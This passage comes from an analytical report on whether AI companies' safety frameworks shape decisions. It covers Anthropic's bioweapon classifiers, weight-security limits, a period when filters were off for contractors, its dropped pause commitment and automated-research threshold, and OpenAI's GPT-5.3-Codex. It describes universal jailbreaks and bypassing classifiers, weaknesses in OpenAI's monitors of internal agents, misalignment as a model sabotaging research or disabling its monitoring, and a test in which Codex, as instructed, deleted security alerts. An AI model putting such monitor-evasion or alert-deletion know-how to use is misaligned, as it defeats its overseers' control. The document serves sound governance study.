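Conceptual use, in which an exercise influences people's thinking, may leave no document behind, so the markers would miss it. A low score is therefore weak evidence against such use. Researchers can still detect some of it by questioning managers before and after an exercise, or by asking them years later what they remember, as they did at Phoedrus. A company that says an exercise guides its decisions should also be able to name a decision that the exercise changed.

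Companies can also fake the markers. Once people know that findings need an owner and a date, they can enter both in a spreadsheet without acting on the findings. Power's critique of ERM predicts this, and a witness at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry complained that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice.

Some markers are much harder to fake than others. A company can name someone responsible for free, but delaying a product because of a bad result costs it money. A marker therefore deserves more trust if the company has met it when doing so was expensive. A company may lack such a record simply because no serious problem has come up, so near misses deserve close attention.

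The hardest objection to answer is that the list of markers came from the same six cases it explains. Some of the features that the successes share will be coincidences. The Gujarat experiment and the insurance rules help a little, since neither was part of the original comparison. A better test is to apply the list to a case from outside the six.

Silicon Valley Bank tested internally whether it could survive a sudden loss of deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse, it repeatedly failed these tests from July 2022. Management was slow to arrange more funding and had not finished by March 2023. It also switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid some of the danger. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

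The bank ran the tests early enough to act on the results, and a shortfall broke a federal rule, so it was supposed to have a consequence. The fourth marker was partly present, because managers could change the assumptions after a bad result. The fifth was weak, because information sent to the board did not properly highlight the liquidity problems until November 2022. The sixth was partly present, since repairs had started but were late. Outsiders could check, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational" and did not demand immediate action.

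The markers therefore identify several points where the exercise lost influence, and the case also shows that a binding rule does little if nobody enforces it. But it is easy to find weaknesses in a bank already known to have failed. The paper *Safety Cases* examines which kinds of research could show whether that method works, and the same question applies to the markers. In a convincing test, researchers would score a few dozen exercises before anyone knew the decisions, then check whether the high-scoring ones changed more plans.

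## Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters meant to stop people from using it to make biological weapons, and with tighter protection against theft of the model. The company had promised in September 2023 to take steps like these once a model became capable enough. As with the Fed's limits on dividends, the consequence was set in advance, but Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

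### From the rule to the launch

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft for models that passed certain capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had defined these two levels in detail but not most of what the higher levels would involve, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

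Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the weapons threshold as "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Because it would be unsafe to test this by asking graduates to build a weapon with a chatbot's help, Anthropic relied on proxy tasks that require some of the same skills, and on sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model.

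Early in 2025, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the threshold to release under ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. After that launch, it decided to give its next, most advanced model the ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before the policy required them, and it expected to need practice.

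So Anthropic had chosen the safeguards before it finished testing Opus 4, and the tests then supported the choice. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might return to ASL-2 if further work showed the extra protection was unnecessary.

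Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, improved only modestly on the same tests and stayed at ASL-2. This is some evidence that the test results influenced the decision, but it is weaker because Anthropic had already reserved ASL-3 for its most advanced model, which Sonnet 4 was not.

Anthropic's handling of doubt is more impressive. BAE left the Nimrod's fire hazard open and unclassified, and the project team then rated it "Tolerable". Anthropic also hadn't settled whether its models were dangerous, but it acted as if they were. It was still unsure in February 2026, when it wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests could not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are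 available before they finish. A company that waited for proof of danger would probably have released several more models without the filters.

### What changed in the product

The main new safeguard was a set of "Constitutional Classifiers", separate language models that check what the user types and what Claude writes, and block certain exchanges as they happen. Staff trained them on artificial examples of three kinds of use: prohibited, possibly legitimate but sensitive, and clearly harmless. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic said it was considering whether to extend their coverage.

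Anthropic concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards, rather than on keeping every dangerous fact from every user. It did so because experts had told it that AI could contribute to biological or chemical misuse mostly by helping with long, difficult projects over many conversations. A universal jailbreak would let someone keep getting help throughout such a project, which is far more useful to them than a single forbidden answer.

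Anthropic also used slower, more accurate monitors to check conversations afterwards, and it paid outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the filters against each new jailbreak within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need, such as vaccine laboratories, could apply for an exemption. Anthropic would check that they were genuine, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past.

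The classifiers require what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing power, and they sometimes block legitimate questions. The policy may have changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, but nothing in the company's account of the decision suggests that it affected whether or when the model launched.

### What changed in security

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without filters. Anthropic required two people to approve sensitive access, controlled which software could run on staff computers, and limited how fast data could leave its systems.

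The last measure works because the weights are very large. Suppose, for illustration, that they take up one terabyte. A thief sending out a gigabyte per second would need about 17 minutes to copy them. At a megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that imposing these limits had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which also made intrusions easier to detect.

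But days before the launch, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet. The standard had never covered highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and from 14 May 2025 it did not cover any sophisticated insiders, according to the change log on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Silicon Valley Bank had also changed its assumptions when it was failing its own tests, though Anthropic at least published its change, which it called a minor revision.

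Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, has described confusion among staff about what ASL-3 required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the model weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, ASL-3 required either more than the company could do in the time available or not much more than it was already doing, depending on the interpretation.

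He nevertheless credits the policy with making Anthropic expand its security work faster, and calls the overall effect on security mixed. Staff worked hard to protect the weights, but he worries that they neglected dull, general improvements that would have guarded against many kinds of attack. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that it still can't stop the most capable state attackers and believes that no other frontier developer can.

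### Whether the policy caused the filters

Anthropic says its policy gave it a reason to develop stronger safeguards, such as the classifiers. A company's own statement is weak evidence, for the reasons Meyer and Rowan gave. Karnofsky's testimony is more useful because he describes how the policy led to the safeguards.

He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. In his account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Getting the rest of the company to cooperate was harder. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners who sold access to Claude used the same classifiers. Most of these people had other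 priorities, and some had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, met regularly with the departments and could point to a published goal when they disagreed.

Karnofsky says that after Anthropic published its case for the safeguards, staff who were considering weakening them often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is a small but believable way for a published document to influence decisions, and it is quite close to what Meyer and Rowan thought organisations would avoid.

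Karnofsky has an interest in the answer. He helped METR develop and promote the idea of such policies in 2023, and he led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which removed its implied promise to pause development if necessary. His account of what had and hadn't worked matches the changes he wanted to make. Wack's account of Shell's failure in 1972 and success in 1973 was convenient for him in the same way. But Karnofsky also volunteers that he isn't sure the filters were worth the effort, which someone just advertising the policy would probably have left out.

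The order of events supports him. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and rapid response to jailbreaks. All four were in place when Opus 4 came out seven months later, so Anthropic had planned the filters well before the launch rather than adding them at the last minute to look responsible. But the plan can't show what Anthropic would have built without a policy, and there are several other possible explanations for the safeguards.

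OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since added filters for biological weapons. OpenAI outlined its own stronger biology safeguards a month after Opus 4 came out, so Anthropic can't simply have been copying it. But the companies were probably hearing similar advice. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a shared warning could have led several companies to build filters around the same time.

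Customer demand is a less likely cause. A large company may prefer a supplier with a reputation for safety, but Karnofsky describes complaints from customers who found the filters a nuisance.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Those requirements took effect after May 2025, and publishing a framework is much easier than running a classifier on every conversation. Anthropic may still have expected stricter laws and wanted to be ready for them.

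The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic employs many people who worry about biological weapons and might have built the filters anyway. The company's later response to hacking gives this some support. Its policy has no threshold for hacking, but ai.rud.is reports that in 2026 Anthropic kept a model with strong hacking abilities from general release until it had suitable safeguards, including broader filters. However, by then the company had run biology filters for a year, which must have made the next set easier to build.

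Anthropic would probably have had some kind of biology filter by 2026 even without the policy. The policy more likely led it to introduce the filters earlier and make them more effective, because a company that had made no commitments could have settled for weaker ones.

### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with bioweapon classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. Contractors use these platforms to talk to a model and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the disclosure from Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026.

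A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so reviewers had nothing to alert them to the problem. Employers had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Tens of thousands of people had unfiltered access by accident, although the plan Anthropic published with Opus 4 allowed it only as an exception for selected users.

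Anthropic later used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to misuse the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

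Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because the conversations were mostly short. That is probably right, but short conversations are not very reassuring by themselves, because someone could spread a long project over many of them, and the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges. Anthropic similarly argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because requests that look harmless separately can add up to a weapons project.

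Because of the gap, Anthropic's first Risk Report also understated the risk. Anthropic published the report in February 2026, while the filters were still off for contractors, and rated the risk very low. It has since admitted that the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed the rating to low. The Nimrod safety case contained the same kind of mistake, since it listed fire equipment that part of the aircraft didn't have, but Anthropic published its own mistake.

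Karnofsky also wrote in February 2026, so his description of departments working together to apply the filters was too favourable in at least one respect, though he presumably didn't know it. Insiders can report honestly on their meetings and still miss a platform that nobody brought up.

Anthropic had tested the filters extensively, but mostly by inviting people to break through them, which can't reveal that the filters are switched off somewhere else. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would suspect that the person had gone around them rather than through them. Anthropic might have found the gap in a day by taking a harmless message that the filters are supposed to block, sending it through every platform, and checking whether it got an answer.

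Anthropic learned of a separate failure in April 2026 from an outside tip. A few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including one of its most capable, which they could use without biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It concluded from the longer gap that similar undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought.

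The gap looks more like an ordinary mistake than decoupling, and it seems to have lasted because everyone assumed the safeguard was on. A company that kept its policy only for show would probably not have paid to run filters on public traffic, and Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted biological misuse, among other activities, since the previous December.

### Scoring the case

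The scores below apply to the decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3. The sixth and seventh scores also reflect how the safeguards worked afterwards.

| Marker | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | Present | Anthropic chose the safeguards after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and before releasing Opus 4. |
| 2. Named choice | Present | The tests concerned which safeguards a particular model needed. |
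| 3. Written response | Partly present | The policy and the 2024 plan set out the response, but Anthropic loosened the security standard days before the launch. |
| 4. Bad result possible | Present | Anthropic admitted that it could not rule out the danger, and reached a different result for Sonnet 4. |
| 5. Answer from someone with power | Partly present | An executive coordinated the work and the board received a written case, but Anthropic's account of the decision does not name anyone who could have refused the launch. |
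| 6. Owner, money and date | Partly present | The filters had staff, computing power and a launch to be ready for. Nobody made sure that they ran on every platform. |
| 7. Outside checks | Partly present | Outsiders attacked the filters, but the public learned of the gap from Anthropic. |

The seventh marker could become stronger. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. It had not requested one for the August report. Such a review would be more useful if the reviewers could inspect the systems themselves, because a reviewer who had read only the February report would have had no reason to ask about contractors.

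The fourth marker was easier to meet because Anthropic could still release the model after a bad result, as long as it added filters and tightened its security. Karnofsky says the mood was different when staff considered the next level of safeguards, which he thought Anthropic could not put in place in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not reached the higher thresholds, although he does not think the company made an unreasonable judgment.

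## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and its threshold for automated research

The safeguards of May 2025 used some of Anthropic's computing power and annoyed some of its customers. Its policy had also promised that Anthropic would stop training or releasing dangerous models until it could protect them well enough, which would have been a much bigger sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it ever had to keep it. Less than nine months later, it told investors that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research.

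### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment" that it would not train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

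Anthropic's commitment to pause was always conditional, and the condition became easier to meet. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, did not require an emergency. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

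### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. They include RAND's Security Level 4, which is stricter than ASL-3 and is meant to stop foreign states from stealing a model. The old policy treated a similar standard as Anthropic's own obligation.

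The new policy added two documents. In a Risk Report every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models taken together, including some it uses only internally, and explain whether their benefits justify that danger. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic says these are public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

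Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model past the threshold for automated research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers the situation that probably worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In an April revision, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, without saying when it would have to.

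### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a second reason that is more relevant to whether risk assessments can be trusted. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, too soon to have the required security ready without a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed one could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would have done the public little good.

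He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Outsiders can't check his view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, and someone who advised on the policy may not be the best judge of it. But his description of the pressure is believable because it embarrasses the company, and because Old Bailey jurors seem to have responded similarly to the death penalty.

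Critics can use the same testimony against Anthropic. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would set the company back. If the company can rewrite the promise once it looks likely to apply, they argue, it was never a commitment. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had given the impression that the promise was binding and had not corrected that impression. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for it.

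Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that doing so openly was better than waiting for the last possible moment. He also argues that the old policy worked mainly by giving staff a public goal that leadership supported, and the biology filters are decent evidence for that. But the critics seem to be right about the pause itself. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so by his own account the promise would probably have failed when it was needed.

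Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. They are less troubled than some critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic had retained the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make a promise it won't keep.

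They also list things Anthropic could have promised without help from its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level. These suggestions weaken the argument from competition, which may explain why a company won't stop for two years but not why it can't promise to employ a certain number of security engineers.

### Redefining the threshold

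The old policy had two thresholds for automated research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. To reach the higher one, it had to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold, along with Anthropic's promise to explain in writing, if a model reached that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new version kept something like the higher threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

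Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now gives two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, if automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

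Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year Anthropic triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, so that its effective scale grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, its effective scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a single year.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling what researchers produce, because progress also depends on computing power for training and for experiments. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, roughly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Since new ideas also get harder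 to find, she guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed by half. Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace doesn't suggest that progress is about to run away. That is sensible for a threshold designed to detect runaway progress, but a company in this position would depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold.

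### The February and August reports

The first Risk Report, in February, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Many of the problems were in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, crude answer options and poor framing, and noted from its own research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

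METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the published report, and wrote a second review to cover the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. The review seems to have improved the report, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6.

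By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is noted that it did so with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. According to the second Risk Report, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

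The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

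In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article he wrote with the help of a bot, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

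So the August report probably wasn't wrong, but it was misleading. In Gujarat, false pollution readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, and a figure of 1.97 with a limit of 2 is somewhat suspicious for the same reason. However, Anthropic gave METR the figures that revealed the problem.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR also had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also appeared on 5 November.

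METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates. The main one is that an index combining many benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

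When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent improvement. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI still could not by itself make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

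These figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Crossing it requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without AI and the fastest pace it had sustained without much help from AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and the actual rate of 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. But this is rough arithmetic on uncertain estimates, and Cotra concluded from the same report that the threshold looked already crossed.

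She noted that her estimate of a tenfold boost to labour is close to the roughly twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff report informally. But METR had warned about this kind of self-report in its review of the February report.

### The announcement in the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and the clearest record of its changing view is in the prospectus for investors. Zinner compared three versions:

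| Date (2026) | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by what it expected of future models. |

The last version adds that the judgment does not rest on what Anthropic had observed from its current models. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that Anthropic doesn't think the model has met the threshold, though the company is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model, while the judgment is about where the company's research is heading.

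Relying on expectations is sensible here. Benchmark scores come in after researchers have finished the work that produced a model, so a company that waits for them will always recognise an acceleration late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. METR saw some forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them.

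Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers may have had as much to do with the disclosure as its safety policy did. METR's assessment had also come out five days before. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same statement that week without the filing or METR's assessment.

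### What meeting the threshold required

Under the policy, Anthropic must now do five things:

- fund and complete ambitious research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for threats from staff and from AI systems
- test systematically whether Claude has dangerous tendencies
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined
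- report on all of this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert

The logs are probably the most relevant to automated research. Anthropic warned investors that parts of its work might become hard for any group of humans to understand and control, and good records would at least let people find out afterwards what the AI systems had done.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to train or release models more slowly. The promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, and with OpenAI and Google so close, Anthropic would struggle to show it had a clear lead. The promises also apply to a model that has crossed the threshold or soon will, and Anthropic could argue that expecting faster progress in general is not the same as having such a model.

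In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still assessing the data, was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Some of the required work had begun before November, because several items were already roadmap goals. There is no public sign that Anthropic delayed a model or changed a training run because of the result.

It also had strong reasons not to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also infers that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If he is right, the danger the threshold detects is also the company's main business goal.

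Under the old policy, the same finding would have forced Anthropic either to slow down or to use its escape clause. It would probably have used the clause, or perhaps found reasons not to announce the finding. So the rewrite may have removed a small chance of a pause and made it easier for Anthropic to admit what was happening. Karnofsky had predicted that Risk Reports would be more honest without the threat of a pause. The November filing illustrates this better than the August report, which is a poor example.

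### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

How much the public learns from evaluators depends heavily on their contracts. In October 2026 METR also reviewed a different part of the August report, on AI systems that might deliberately cause harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had seen only the internal report, so there was less to remove.

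That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, an arrangement similar to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

The 11-week assessment shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, especially for a company worried about a race, but it would justify hiding almost any good evidence that AI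 is speeding up research. METR began this work two months before the October announcement, so later reports may reveal more.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The resulting figure would have been useful because it is harder to fake than a statement of priorities.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when the factories no longer chose or paid them. METR meets only the payment half of that condition, because Anthropic still decides which outside reviewers get access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague check that person's work.

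OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such a request can matter a lot if OpenAI is about to release the model concerned.

Evaluators with access can sometimes get problems fixed. In an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. The repairs are a clearer consequence than anything that has publicly followed from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, perhaps because patching a monitor is a much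 smaller sacrifice than slowing down research.

### Scoring the case

These scores apply to Anthropic's decisions in 2026 to keep developing and releasing models as AI accelerated its research.

| Marker | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | Partly present | Anthropic can act on expected progress, but it admits that it has recognised an acceleration late, and it kept releasing models throughout. |
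| 2. Named choice | Partly present | Risk Reports must explain whether to continue development, but the threshold is not tied to a particular launch or training run. |
| 3. Written response | Partly present | The policy lists what Anthropic must do. It removed the promise to pause before the threshold was met. |
| 4. Bad result possible | Present | Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though only after making the consequences milder. |
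| 5. Answer from someone with power | Partly present | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each Risk Report. The filing does not name anyone who has to answer the November finding. |
| 6. Owner, money and date | Partly present | The roadmap sets public goals, but the policy guarantees no minimum staff or spending. |
| 7. Outside checks | Partly present | METR saw private data and disagreed in public, but readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded it. |

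The third score would have been higher in 2025, when the policy still implied a pause, and the fourth would probably have been lower. Anthropic could raise the third score in a future Risk Report by naming a milder step that it would take alone, such as waiting 30 days before letting a much stronger model work on its successor.

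## Releases at OpenAI, Google and xAI that tested their written rules

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it. Critics accuse OpenAI, Google and xAI of the more serious failure of releasing models without doing what their published rules required. Many of the complaints come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against all three companies. The companies' own documents support much, but not all, of that case.

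### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each capability threshold, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model, and against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model itself acts against OpenAI's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or switching off the software that monitors it.

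So the disputed rule concerned how OpenAI's own staff used the model, not whether customers could have it. The news report *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) doesn't make this distinction.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In the most realistic test, which uses simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. In one scenario it set off the alarms, found a key in a log file and used the key to delete the alerts. The model was following instructions, since its task was to evade detection, but this kind of skill would help a misaligned model.

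OpenAI considered these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, an outside firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI rated the model High anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The rating affected the release. OpenAI added a system that monitors conversations about cybersecurity, sends some risky requests to a weaker model, and requires people who often ask for high-risk help to prove their identity. It did less about misalignment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

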